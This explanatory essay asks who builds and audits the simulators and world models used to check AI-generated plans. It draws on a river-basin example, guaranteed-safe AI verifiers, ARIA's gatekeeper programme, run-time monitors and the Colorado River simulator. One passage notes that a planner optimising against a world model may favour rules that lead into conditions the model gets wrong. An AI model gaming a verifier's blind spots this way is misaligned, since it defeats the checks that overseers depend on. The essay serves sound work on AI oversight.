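# Who builds and checks the simulators used to test AI-generated plans

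## What a simulator for testing plans must do

A simulator is a model that takes a plan and a set of assumptions about the world and computes the consequences. Engineers, armies and governments use simulators to test decisions that they cannot safely try in reality. People can also use them to test AI-generated plans that are too large or intricate to judge by reading, before anyone acts on them. The results are only as good as the simulator, so someone has to build it and show that it is trustworthy.

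The planner is the AI system that proposes the plan. A world model is any representation of how the world responds to actions, whether written by hand or learned from data. A simulator is a world model that someone can run.

### A plan for a river basin

Suppose that a planner proposes a thirty-year plan for operating the reservoirs of an imaginary river basin, which has four reservoirs, two cities, a large irrigation district, several hydroelectric plants and a protected wetland near the river's mouth. The plan's several thousand rules set how much water each dam releases in a given month, depending on the season, the snow in the mountains and the levels of all four reservoirs. An official can read any one rule and find it sensible, but can't work out by reading the rules how they will interact over 360 months, because each month's releases change the conditions under which the next month's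 rules apply.

The simulator does this by bookkeeping. For each reservoir it solves a water balance:

storage next month = storage this month + inflow − release − evaporation

If a reservoir holds 800 million cubic metres at the start of May, 120 million flow in, the rule sets a release of 150 million and 10 million evaporate, the reservoir starts June with 760 million. The simulator applies the June rule for a reservoir at that level, passes the released water downstream, subtracts what the cities and farms take, and moves on to July. After 360 monthly rounds, it has recorded how low each reservoir fell, in which months a city went short, how much power the plants generated and how much water reached the wetland. Real basins such as the Colorado have models of this general kind.

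*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of long-term planning from the research institute RAND, sorts the ingredients of such an exercise into four groups. Levers are the actions open to the decision-makers, here the operating rules. Exogenous uncertainties are conditions outside their control, such as rainfall, population growth and the price of electricity. Relationships are the equations that connect actions and conditions to results. Measures are the standards people use to rank the results. If the officials also state precisely which outcomes are acceptable, for example that neither city may go short for more than two months in a row, they have written a safety specification, which each run either meets or fails.

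Each simulator run covers only one possible future, so in a stress test, analysts run a plan under many different assumptions to find those under which it fails. For the river basin, they might vary average inflow from 30 percent below to 10 percent above its historical level, let demand grow slowly or fast, place the worst drought early or late, and test the rules under a few thousand combinations. The useful result is a list of the combinations in which the rules fail and what they have in common.

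Lempert and colleagues ran this kind of test on a strategy for combining economic growth with a healthy environment over the twenty-first century. They used a modified version of Wonderland, a small model of economy, population and environment that divides the world into a North and a South. The strategy, called Safety Valve, sets ten-year milestones for pollution per unit of output and relaxes them if they prove too expensive. They sampled evenly across the uncertain inputs and kept 2,278 futures with plausible population figures. Safety Valve failed in 51 of these futures, where failure meant a regret of more than 2 percent. Regret is the strategy's shortfall against the best strategy available in the same future.

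Those 51 cases are about 2 percent of the sample, but the probability that the strategy fails is unknown because nobody knows how likely each sampled future is. Lempert and colleagues therefore calculated how likely the bad futures would have to be before a different strategy became the better choice. Each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as any other future. They left the people making the decision to judge whether the bad futures are that likely.

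### Predicting and exploring

Bankes (1992) had worked out the reasoning behind this way of using models a decade earlier in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, which separates predictive models from exploratory ones. A predictive model can be trusted when its forecasts match experiments or past data. Some very large programs have passed that test, including digital wind tunnels and codes that simulate nuclear explosions. Models of most systems that concern policymakers can't be tested this way, because nobody can run the experiment, the historical record is too thin, the theory is immature, the starting conditions are guesswork, or small errors in the inputs grow into large errors in the results.

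Bankes calls a run of an exploratory model a computational experiment. It shows what would follow if the assumptions were true, but people must argue outside the model about whether they are true. His later article, *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), contrasts this approach with consolidating knowledge into one package and using it to predict. Officials need the river-basin simulator to answer conditional questions, not to forecast the rainfall of 2047. For example, would the rules still keep both cities supplied if inflow fell by a fifth while the cities grew by a third?

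Officials can learn more from a failure in such a test than from a success. If the simulator produces a future in which the rules empty a reservoir, the officials can trace the failure month by month and judge whether the chain of events is credible. If it is, they have a reason to reject or amend the plan, even though the simulator cannot forecast anything. If the simulator produces no failure, they have learned only that the plan holds up under every combination of conditions the analysts ran, given the equations the builder wrote. How reassuring this is depends on whether the equations leave out anything important.

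An exploratory simulator does not need to forecast well, but it must contain the mechanisms that could make the plan fail. A blind spot is a real mechanism or condition that a planner or simulator does not represent. Lempert and colleagues illustrate the problem with World3, the computer model behind the *Limits to Growth* study of the early 1970s. Its runs tended strongly to end with the world economy exhausting its resources and collapsing. Economists objected that World3 contained no prices. In a real market, a scarce resource becomes expensive, and people use less of it or find a substitute. No setting of World3's inputs could have shown that effect, because the model had no equation for it. Wonderland, as its users point out, does not represent education, so it cannot be used to test a policy of building schools.

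Adding runs does not close a gap of this kind. If the river-basin equations omit the link between wells and the river, so will all ten thousand futures. After their stress test, Lempert and colleagues showed the results to RAND experts and asked them to think of surprises that might make Safety Valve fail. The experts proposed a leap in technology, a global epidemic and a generation that no longer cared about the natural world. The analysts represented each with a fairly simple change to the model's structure. With technology surprises included, a fresh sample gave 61 failures in 2,264 futures, and the odds needed to abandon Safety Valve fell from nearly ten times to about five. Safety Valve held up, though the analysts concede that with more time, a better process or more extensive changes to the model, the experts could have found surprises that called it into question.

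Lempert and colleagues advise builders to err on the side of including futures that may be impossible, which would look odd in a predictive model. If a suspicious future turns out to decide the result, people can examine it and throw it out, but they cannot examine a future that the simulator never produces. But a set containing every imaginable future would support no conclusion, because every plan fails in some imaginable future, and officials who took every such failure seriously would reject good plans along with bad ones. Someone has to decide which failures are plausible, and this is a good part of the work of testing a plan that people cannot judge by reading.

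Builders also tend to represent in detail whatever they know how to model well and to ignore what they do not, which Bankes observes biases the results. In the river basin, they would model evaporation carefully but might leave out how farmers behave in the fifth year of a drought. He argues that adding detail does not solve this, because "no amount of detail can provide validation, only the illusion of realism". He recommends starting from the question the model has to answer, and building several smaller models with different assumptions instead of one enormous one. For a plan under test, the question is what could make it fail, and a builder who starts there will spend less effort on evaporation and more on the farmers.

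### Building, verifying and validating

Human experts could build the simulator, as hydrologists and engineers do for rivers today. The planner could build it, since a system able to write thousands of operating rules can presumably model a river too. Or an AI system that had no part in writing the plan could build it.

A simulator also has to be verified and validated, whoever builds it. Verification means checking that the simulator's code does what its design says (the word also covers checking that a plan meets a specification inside a model). Validation means checking that the simulator matches the world well enough for the decision at hand. For the river-basin simulator, a verifier would check that the program subtracts evaporation only once, and a validator would check whether the basin loses water in a way the design omits. Code that passes verification can still be useless for the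 decision if the design leaves out something that matters.

Different parties can hold these jobs, and in military modelling they often do. The US Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.61 (DoD, 2024) ties validation to a "specific intended use" and adds a further step, accreditation, in which an authority certifies a model as acceptable for a specific purpose. On that principle, approving the river-basin simulator for drought planning would not show that it is fit for flood control. The Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on whether models represent foreign forces accurately, while each military department validates the representation of its own forces in models that several users share. Under the Coast Guard's *COMDTINST 5200.40*, a Developer builds the model and must follow a test plan written by a separate Verification and Validation Agent, who also reports the evidence.

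Because building and validating a simulator are separate jobs, officials might accept one that the planner wrote if somebody else could validate it thoroughly. But the validator needs some knowledge of the basin that did not come from the builder, or the validator will overlook the same things the builder did.

### The chance of approving a flawed plan

Suppose that officials approve every plan that passes the simulator. A plan is flawed if the planner missed something that would make the plan fail in reality. Then:

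chance that a flawed plan is approved = chance that the plan is flawed × chance that the simulator misses the flaw, given that the planner missed it

Hypothetical numbers show how much the last term matters. Suppose 10 percent of plans are flawed and the simulator never rejects a sound plan. If the simulator misses 10 percent of the flaws that the planner missed, 1 percent of all plans are both flawed and approved, and about one approved plan in 91 is flawed. If the simulator shares many of the planner's blind spots, it might miss 60 percent of those flaws. Then 6 percent of all plans are both flawed and approved, and one approved plan in 16 is flawed.

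The condition "given that the planner missed it" is easy to leave out, but it matters because a simulator could catch 90 percent of all the mistakes anyone might make about rivers and still catch only 40 percent of the mistakes this planner actually makes. The test cannot reveal a blind spot that the planner and simulator share. Independence is the degree to which one system's errors are unrelated to another's.

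Software engineers met the same difficulty when they had separate teams write the same program, hoping that one version would work where another failed. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that the assumption that versions fail independently has proved untenable. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, summarised in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, is that some cases are harder than others for every team.

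A planner and a simulator built with no contact between them can still fail together often, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose one river basin in six contains a mechanism so obscure that any competent builder has a 60 percent chance of overlooking it, and that nobody overlooks anything in the other five. Across many such basins, the planner produces flawed plans 10 percent of the time (one sixth of 60 percent), and the simulator builder also errs in 10 percent of basins. But the planner errs only in the hard basins, where the simulator has a 60 percent chance of missing the flaw. Both therefore fail together in 6 percent of basins, six times the 1 percent obtained by multiplying the two error rates. In general, if θ is the chance that a builder overlooks something in a given basin, the average rate of joint failure is the squared mean of θ plus the variance of θ, here 0.01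 + 0.05. Common training data or copied code would add to this overlap.

Running the same simulator again on the same plan does not help find its faults. Littlewood and colleagues explain that software faults are systematic, so a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. Chance plays a part only because nobody knows which inputs will come up, which for a simulator means which plans and basins. A second method of checking can help, and Littlewood, Popov and colleagues find in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that the value of combining methods depends on how good each one is and on the dependence between them.

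Improving the planner may not help either. If 10 percent of plans are flawed and the simulator misses 60 percent of the flaws, then 6 percent of all plans are flawed but approved. A better planner might stop making only the mistakes that the simulator would have caught. The share of flawed plans would then fall from 10 to 6 percent, but the simulator would miss all the remaining flaws, so 6 percent of plans would still be flawed but approved. To know whether an improvement would help, officials would need to estimate how strongly the planner's mistakes and the simulator's are related. Littlewood and colleagues call such an assessment hard even for ordinary software, but researchers have begun to measure how often different AI models make the same mistakes.

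## The world model in guaranteed-safe AI

Officials who worry about a planner's blind spots can check its output against a world model that people have examined, instead of trusting the planner. Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals built on this idea. Its supporters want a proof that a plan meets a safety specification in every future the world model allows, whereas a stress test covers only a sample of futures.

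### From open agencies to a general framework

David Dalrymple sketched an early version in 2022 under his online name, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. *Gaia Network*, a later proposal that builds on his plan, quotes a summary of it in which "near-AGIs" (AI systems close to general human ability) would build a detailed simulation of the world. Another AI system would then be trained inside the simulation and formally verified there to avoid catastrophic outcomes. The plan depended on the hypothesis that a machine could learn a world model that was broad enough to be useful and that a group of people could still understand as well as they understand existing science.

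In 2023 Drexler, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, contrasted a single agent that plans in private and acts on its plans with an "open agency" that divides the labour. In an open agency, generative models propose varied plans, independent critics help people choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps with budgets and schedules. Drexler adds that these are roles, and that one large model could in principle fill any or all of them. This matters to an official who wants an independent test, because a critic and a planner that run on the same model may well share blind spots.

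*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turned these ideas into a general framework with three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier checks the AI system's output against the specification inside the world model and returns a guarantee. This may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches the true figure with more computing time. The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, should overstate the range of possible outcomes.

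Without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs. For the river basin, it could prove that the planner's rules never call for a dam to release more water than its gates can pass, but not that the wetland gets enough water, because that depends on rain, evaporation and how much the farmers take.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. A verifier that fills in a test template at random is at level 3, which is roughly where the river-basin stress test belongs. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered. At level 9, it gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, relative to the world model.

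Finding such a proof may take a very capable AI system, but people don't have to trust that system, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check the finished proof. A proof checker cannot validate the world model, so people need another way to check it.

### Builders and auditors at each level

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank kinds of world model from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would give if successfully built. Each level implies who builds the model and who can audit it, though they did not design the scale to divide up the work.

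| Level | World model | Who builds it | Who can audit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions lie hidden in the training data and the code | Nobody | Nobody, as no one has written the assumptions down |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A training process | People can compare its outputs with data but cannot read its workings |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models with probabilities | A training process | People can test whether it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature |
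| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, possibly machine-generated | People, machines or both | Human experts, who audit all of it |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical laws | People, machines or both | A proof checker, with people vouching for the physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nobody | People audit only the specification |

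At levels 1 through 3, a machine may build most of the world model. The levels differ in how much of the model people can inspect. At level 2, hydrologists might check whether the system gives reasonable weight to a standard groundwater model. This would reveal if the system had missed known science, but not if it had missed something the hydrologists had also missed. At level 3, experts have to read the whole model, which limits its size.

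When a language model writes the world model as a program, Dalrymple and colleagues expect the result to reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, again depending on how thoroughly people audit it.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" is harder to follow on hand-built models. It places them at level 4 or 5, but level 5 by definition has no world model, and level 4 requires a proof that connects the model to physical law. The paper's own examples include epidemic simulators, which people do not normally derive from physics. By its definitions, an epidemic simulator that experts wrote and reviewed belongs at level 3. The higher ranking may reflect the purpose of the scale, since the paper argues that manual work gives people the best understanding of a model's assumptions and of where it applies. Either way, the ranking reflects a judgement about transparency and is not evidence that hand-built models predict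 well.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that it may be impossible to write an accurate enough model by hand for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem, and that a machine will have to learn or generate it. Many of the plans that people cannot judge by reading concern such systems. For those plans, machines would build most of the model and people would audit it.

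One system can mix levels. Engineers might require level 5 for a water gauge but use a much weaker model of the people downstream. If a guarantee depends on both, the weaker model limits how reliable the guarantee is.

### Proofs from an inexact model

A proof about an inexact model can hold in the real world if the model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes every outcome the real system can produce, and possibly others. If a plan is acceptable in every outcome the model includes, it is also acceptable in every outcome that can really occur.

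Take one reservoir in the imaginary basin. It holds 500 million cubic metres, and the safety specification says that it must never fall below 100 million. Each month between 40 and 120 million flow in, the city takes 30 million and between 5 and 10 million evaporate. The farmers take anything from nothing to 60 million, which is all their canal can carry. In the worst month, the change in storage is therefore

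40 − 30 − 10 − 60 = −60 million

After six such months the reservoir holds 140 million. The verifier can prove the plan safe for six months without knowing what the farmers will do, but not for seven, because the reservoir might then hold 80 million.

The farmers' part of this calculation shows how the framework handles people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and they remark that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They instead propose a nondeterministic model, which gives a set of possible behaviours without saying how likely each one is. The verifier must check the plan against all of them. In the example, the set is every withdrawal from 0 to 60 million, a range the modeller can set from the size of the canal without a theory of how farmers think.

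This caution makes the verifier reject some good plans. Real farmers might leave fields unplanted in the fifth dry month, which would prevent seven worst-case months in a row. The model cannot exclude that sequence, so the seven-month plan fails the test. Over 360 months, the ranges could grow so wide that no useful plan would pass.

A modeller can narrow the ranges so that the plan passes, but the new limits must be correct. Suppose some farmers have private pumps on the reservoir, which raise the most that all the farmers can take together to 75 million. The reservoir can now lose 75 million a month and hold only 50 million after six months. The six-month proof contains no mistake, but the model was never a sound overapproximation, because the modeller didn't know about the pumps. Using wide ranges, like adding runs to a stress test, doesn't account for a mechanism that the model leaves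 out.

Dalrymple and colleagues state the condition for a sound abstraction exactly. Let f describe how the real state changes in one step and g how the model's simplified state changes. Let a connect each real state with the simplified states that describe it. The model is sound if

f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

reading each side from left to right. If someone lets the real system take a step and then simplifies the result, the answer must lie within what the model allows when that person simplifies first and then takes a step in the model. When this holds for every single step, it holds for any number of steps.

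A modeller can assign probabilities to quantities with a long record, such as rainfall. The framework calls for world models that include both Bayesian uncertainty, to which people can attach probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, to which they cannot. Suppose each month has a 0.2 probability of being dry, with an inflow of 40 million, and is otherwise wet, with an inflow of 120 million. The farmers may still take any amount up to 60 million. The reservoir can then fall below its limit within seven months only if all seven are dry. If the months are independent, the probability that it does is at most 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000, whatever the farmers do.

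But dry months tend to come in runs. If another dry month follows a dry one with probability 0.7, the figure becomes 0.2 × 0.7⁶, or about 1 in 42. This one assumption about droughts changes the result by a factor of more than 1,800, and a verifier would certify either number, depending on which model it received.

### How errors add up over time

Some of a world model's assumptions will be false some of the time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much of the guarantee remains. Suppose that a verifier has proved that a plan meets its specification for n steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The plan then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

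(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 0.90 for 100 steps, 0.37 for 1,000, and 0.70 for the 360 months of the river-basin plan. To raise the last figure to 0.99, the builder would need a model that goes wrong less than once in about 36,000 months.

The formula gives a lower limit, and a plan may succeed despite many model errors. A slight error in estimating evaporation, for example, will not empty a reservoir. The hard part is finding ε, which has to cover the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. Past performance is some guide when people have used a model for years under steady conditions. But a new plan may push the basin into conditions with no record, and a planner that searches for rules that score well in the model may tend to pick ones that lead to conditions the model gets wrong. A missing mechanism also causes repeated errors rather than a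 small risk each month. A model that omits the link between wells and the river is wrong in every month of heavy pumping.

One remedy is to verify the plan for a short period and then verify it again. With ε = 0.001 a month, a one-year guarantee is about 0.988. But over thirty years, the yearly guarantees multiply to about 0.70 again, so shorter periods help only if people find and correct the model's errors between verifications.

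While the system operates, a run-time monitor compares incoming observations with what the world model allows and raises an alarm when they don't match. Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup to take over at that point, because simply switching the system off may be dangerous, as it would be with the controller of a moving car.

In the reservoir example, the backup could be an order to close the farmers' canal. The worst monthly change then becomes 40 − 30 − 10 = 0, so the reservoir stops falling. The planner's rules may run in any month that begins with at least 160 million cubic metres of water, because one worst month would leave 100 million and the backup could keep it there. The verifier needs to check only one month ahead instead of 360. Control engineers call this a simplex architecture, in which a simple backup can take over from a main controller that nobody has fully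 verified.

Monitoring with a backup works here because officials can close a canal. If a plan calls for flooding a valley, no backup can restore the valley afterwards, and a monitor would detect the model's error too late. The world model has to be good enough before anyone takes an irreversible step like that.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research, built a programme on these ideas with Dalrymple as its first director. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI-based safeguard that lets an autonomous system act only within limits that people have agreed. He wanted frontier models, the most capable general AI systems of the day, to be trained further so that they could help write the world model and specifications, search for proofs, and serve as the basis for controllers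 simple enough to verify.

Under this thesis, AI assistants would help draft the world model. They would extract data from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, pull equations out of scientific papers, suggest ways to combine them, and discuss parts of the model with human experts, much as programmers review one another's code. Teams of people would then audit the model, because it would be the "root of trust" for everything the verifier certifies. The modelling language must therefore be readable by people and usable by a proof checker. Dalrymple aimed for levels 2 to 4 of the world-model scale.

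He also wanted models from different fields to fit together. A lockdown in an epidemic model, for example, should change electricity demand in a model of the power grid. Such links help expose blind spots, since a specialist in one field can easily leave out an effect that belongs to another.

Dalrymple restricted the early applications to domains that are "known in principle" and "predictable in principle". In the first kind, scientists broadly agree on how the domain works and can measure what they need, so the main difficulty is the number of interacting parts. In the second, tiny differences in the starting conditions do not greatly change the outcome. He also looked for domains with an existing method of prediction or control, so that people could compare the new method with it. His candidates included electricity grids, supply chains and telecommunications networks, along with harder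 cases such as epidemics and climate under different interventions. A river basin would easily qualify if the model covered only its dams and canals, but not if it also had to predict thirty years of decisions by farmers and city governments.

In November 2025 ARIA abandoned the machine-learning strand, under which it had planned to pay one institution to adapt frontier models to these jobs. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities a dedicated team would have developed would arrive without one. He had come to think he would probably select no team.

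Ammann wrote the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026, after she became programme director. She writes that £18 million went to the tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. Another reason she gives for the new direction is that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity.

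The pivot also changes who would build the world models. ARIA now expects general frontier models to do much of the drafting, and an official's planner may well be a general frontier model too. If so, human auditors would be the main safeguard against a blind spot the two share. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions as machines take over the proofs, and the programme is funding tools that would show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. She hopes such tools could let a small team oversee a much larger number of AI agents, but she writes that how much the agents can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

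Scientific modelling in fields such as climate, epidemiology, ecology and macroeconomics remains one of the programme's goals, but Ammann writes that these fields may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". A consistency check could reveal that two parts of a climate model contradict each other, but not that both leave out the same process. A model like World3, which had no prices, might pass it. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues imagined an AI system that would propose ways to engineer the climate, along with verification that they would stabilise it. Ammann instead aims to make models in such fields easier to audit and more useful to decision-makers, without certifying an AI system to act on its own.

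### The dispute over feasibility

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, likes formal verification as a tool but is sceptical of the larger claims made for it. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that with a world model, a specification and a verifier "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, which means listing the dangers and asking directly why each would or would not be a problem.

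Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps critics dispute assumptions that someone has written down, such as the size of the canal. It helps less with things the model leaves out, such as the private pumps.

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI have a better argument for shifting the problem from the plans to the world model. They point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. If a world model is likewise simpler than the plans people test in it, experts can check the model once and use it for many plans. The river basin example partly supports this, because the water balance takes one line while the plan has several thousand rules. The argument is weaker for models of farmers or voters, because nobody knows the rules that govern their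 behavior.

Critics object that biology, medicine and the study of societies have nothing like a complete set of rules from which someone could derive a plan's effects. The debate often focuses on machines that make DNA to order. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, had earlier proposed requiring proof that these machines' products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said that this would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

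Supporters can answer in two ways. The first is to look for a conservative test that needs far less biology. For example, a verifier might reject any sequence that codes for a protein able to help a virus enter a human cell, without predicting how ill anyone would become. This test would block some useful gene therapies, which also need to enter cells. It would be sound only for viral infection. A gene for a toxin could pass, so the test would need further rules for every other way DNA can do harm.

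The other answer is to design the machine so that people can check it. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, Tegmark and Omohundro want engineers to start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors that provably meet their specifications, then build larger systems whose proofs rest on those of the parts. For a DNA synthesiser built this way, a board of biologists could approve a list of sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. The proof would be manageable because the board, rather than the machine, would judge what each sequence does in the body. Hatfield-Dodds could object that this moves the problem again, but it would move to people who already make such judgements. Officials could similarly allow a planner only those plans that a simple, well-tested model can judge, and accept that they would lose some good plans.

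Critics also doubt that people could ever measure enough of a body or a society to give the model the right starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on what human cells contain. Overapproximation partly answers the objection by letting the model use a range of possible values instead of an exact one. A modeller who knows only that a reservoir holds at least 500 million cubic metres can still prove that it will last six months. But the ranges must stay narrow. If an error doubles at every step, an uncertainty of 1 percent exceeds 100 percent after seven steps, and the model can no longer rule out any outcome. Dalrymple's requirement that a domain be predictable in principle excludes such cases from the programme, which makes the claim of feasibility much easier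 to believe but also much narrower.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if AI systems can become dangerous by reliably carrying out complicated plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but the accurate model might exist only inside the dangerous system, in a form nobody can read. They also expect that people will sometimes have to trade readability for accuracy. Their argument therefore gives more reason to think that machines can build world models than that people can check them.

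The two sides disagree less about run-time monitoring than they first seem to. The guarantee covers what happens in the model, so an engineer has good reason to also want a monitor that detects signs that the world has departed from it. This answers sceptics who ask why a system with a guarantee would need a monitor. But the word "guarantee" then suggests more than the combination can deliver, particularly to officials who may never read the assumptions.

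Formal verification has its clearest successes in software. Ammann cites a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA that used formally verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, in real systems, including a manned helicopter. The components withstood sustained attacks by testers. Dalrymple and colleagues point to controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars, for which engineers have written adequate world models by hand because they know or control the operating environment.

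Attackers have broken into even formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. Ammann notes that anyone who receives a proof from somebody else also needs a reason to believe that it concerns the system actually in use. Both problems arise with machines that people designed in full. A modeller of a river basin has no such design for most of what flows through it or for the people who live there, and has to work from observation.

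## Simulators built by human experts

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in seven US states and Mexico, and hydrologists have built a simulator of it from observation. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages much of the river's water, developed the Colorado River Simulation System (CRSS) in the 1980s. Its two regional offices in the basin still maintain the model, according to the bureau's *General Modeling Information*. The bureau has used this same simulator to test plans from rival groups of states for sharing the river.

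### Building the Colorado River simulator

A builder first has to choose the model's boundaries. The Bureau of Reclamation's *CRSS Model Documentation* (2026) describes a model of 15 reservoirs and about 359 water users, whom the modellers group into 184 diversions. CRSS simulates the period from the end of 2026 to the end of 2060 in monthly steps. The bureau uses separate models for water temperature, smallmouth bass and blowing dust. Some choices are politically delicate, because the modellers have to assume how much water Mexico would receive in a shortage. The bureau states that this assumption does not represent US policy.

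The builders then write the equations. CRSS runs in RiverWare, river-modelling software from the University of Colorado Boulder. Each part of the river system is an object with its own equations, and the software passes results from one object to the next. A separate, ranked list of rules sets the water releases and deliveries, according to the university. In the original version, programmers wrote the operating rules into the code, which made the rules hard to change. Now the bureau can swap the rules to test two states' plans on the same simulated river.

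Next come the parameters, which the modellers estimate from measurements. The most important input is natural flow, the water that would pass a point if nobody had dammed or diverted the river upstream. Nobody can measure it directly, so hydrologists reconstruct it, roughly as follows:

natural flow = measured flow + water consumed upstream + water added to upstream reservoirs

The reconstructed record begins in 1906. If the consumption figures are wrong, the natural flow estimates will be too. Other parameters are simple averages. For example, the modellers estimated how much water joins the river between Glen Canyon Dam and a gauge at Lees Ferry, a short way downstream, by averaging the difference between the dam's releases and the gauge readings from 2006 to 2021.

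In 2023 the bureau revised CRSS to reduce a bias in how it represented water use in the upper basin. Earlier versions started from demands that the modellers had already lowered to allow for shortages. The new version starts from full demands and calculates shortages from the water available and limits on farm diversions. The modellers calibrated these limits, meaning they adjusted them until the model's results matched historical gauge records. The bureau had already used earlier versions to prepare the 2007 operating rules and negotiate the 2019 drought plans, so experts can evidently use a simulator for major decisions long before they reduce a bias in it.

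Affected parties also need to understand the simulator well enough to challenge it. In 2023 the Bureau of Reclamation gave six training webinars for states, tribes, irrigation districts, environmental groups and others. It then worked with outside specialists to decide what counted as acceptable performance for 17 resources, including water deliveries, electricity and fish. This took three to six meetings per resource, according to the bureau's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), where DMDU stands for decision-making under deep uncertainty. When the bureau published its draft analysis, it received 18,127 submissions, of which 785 were unique and most were form letters, according to its *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*.

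### The basin study of 2012

The seven Colorado River Basin states and the Bureau of Reclamation jointly funded and managed a study of the river's next fifty years. The study took nearly three years, and RAND researchers designed the stress test with the bureau's staff and two engineering firms (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012, *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*).

The study team ran CRSS in 23,508 futures, which combined different sequences of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for reservoir operations. Two of the main tests were whether the upper basin would deliver an average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet (about 9.25 billion cubic metres) of water a year to the lower basin over every ten-year period, and whether Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, would stay above an elevation of 1,000 feet.

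The analysts looked for what the failures under existing management had in common. The lower basin was vulnerable when average flow at Lees Ferry fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and the river had an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. The historical record contained such conditions, so officials could not dismiss these failures as artefacts of an extreme climate projection.

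The team then tested four portfolios of remedies. Stakeholders drew up one that stressed reliable supply and another that stressed the environment. The third combined all the options from those two, and the fourth contained only the options they shared. A simulated manager started the next project on the list when the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the large reservoir upstream, and the previous five years of flow fell below set thresholds. The same portfolio could therefore lead to different investments in different futures.

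Groves and colleagues report that urban conservation, agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination were consistently effective. Options such as ocean desalination involved harder trade-offs, and the states still had to decide who would use less water.

### The operating rules after 2026

The rules for Lake Powell and Lake Mead were due to expire in 2026, and the bureau began formal work on replacements in June 2023. According to a RiverWare (2023) presentation, as part of this work the bureau connected CRSS, a simulator built by people, to Borg, a search algorithm that can quickly generate and test thousands of operating policies. The bureau planned to use CRSS to test the policies that Borg generated.

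It also opened a public website where anyone could design a strategy and test it in CRSS against thousands of possible futures. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 strategies, a number that passed 500 before the site closed in March 2026. The tool helped shape the shortage and release rules in one of the alternatives the bureau formally analysed, but it was simpler than the full analysis. RiverWare's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Tool Training Session* (2023) warns that the tool left out operations at other reservoirs, voluntary conservation and the division of shortages among users.

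For the formal stress test, the bureau combined 400 sequences of river flow with three sets of starting reservoir levels to produce 1,200 futures for each alternative. Like the RAND analysts, it did not estimate how likely each future was. It ranked the alternatives by the share of futures in which each met a given goal, then used a machine-learning algorithm to find the drought conditions that best separated success from failure.

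One result was that under the Supply Driven alternative, which grew out of talks among the seven states, Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over ten years. The dam can't generate power if the lake falls more than ten feet below that level. The river averaged 11.8 million in the worst ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, so officials only have to judge whether a decade that dry could happen again.

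The upper-basin and lower-basin states had also submitted separate plans. The Bureau of Reclamation ran preliminary simulations and concluded that neither plan was a suitable basis for operating the two reservoirs together. It did not analyse either as a full alternative, according to its *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026). US law requires an EIS, or environmental impact statement, for major federal decisions. Whoever runs a shared simulator can therefore influence which plans are fully tested.

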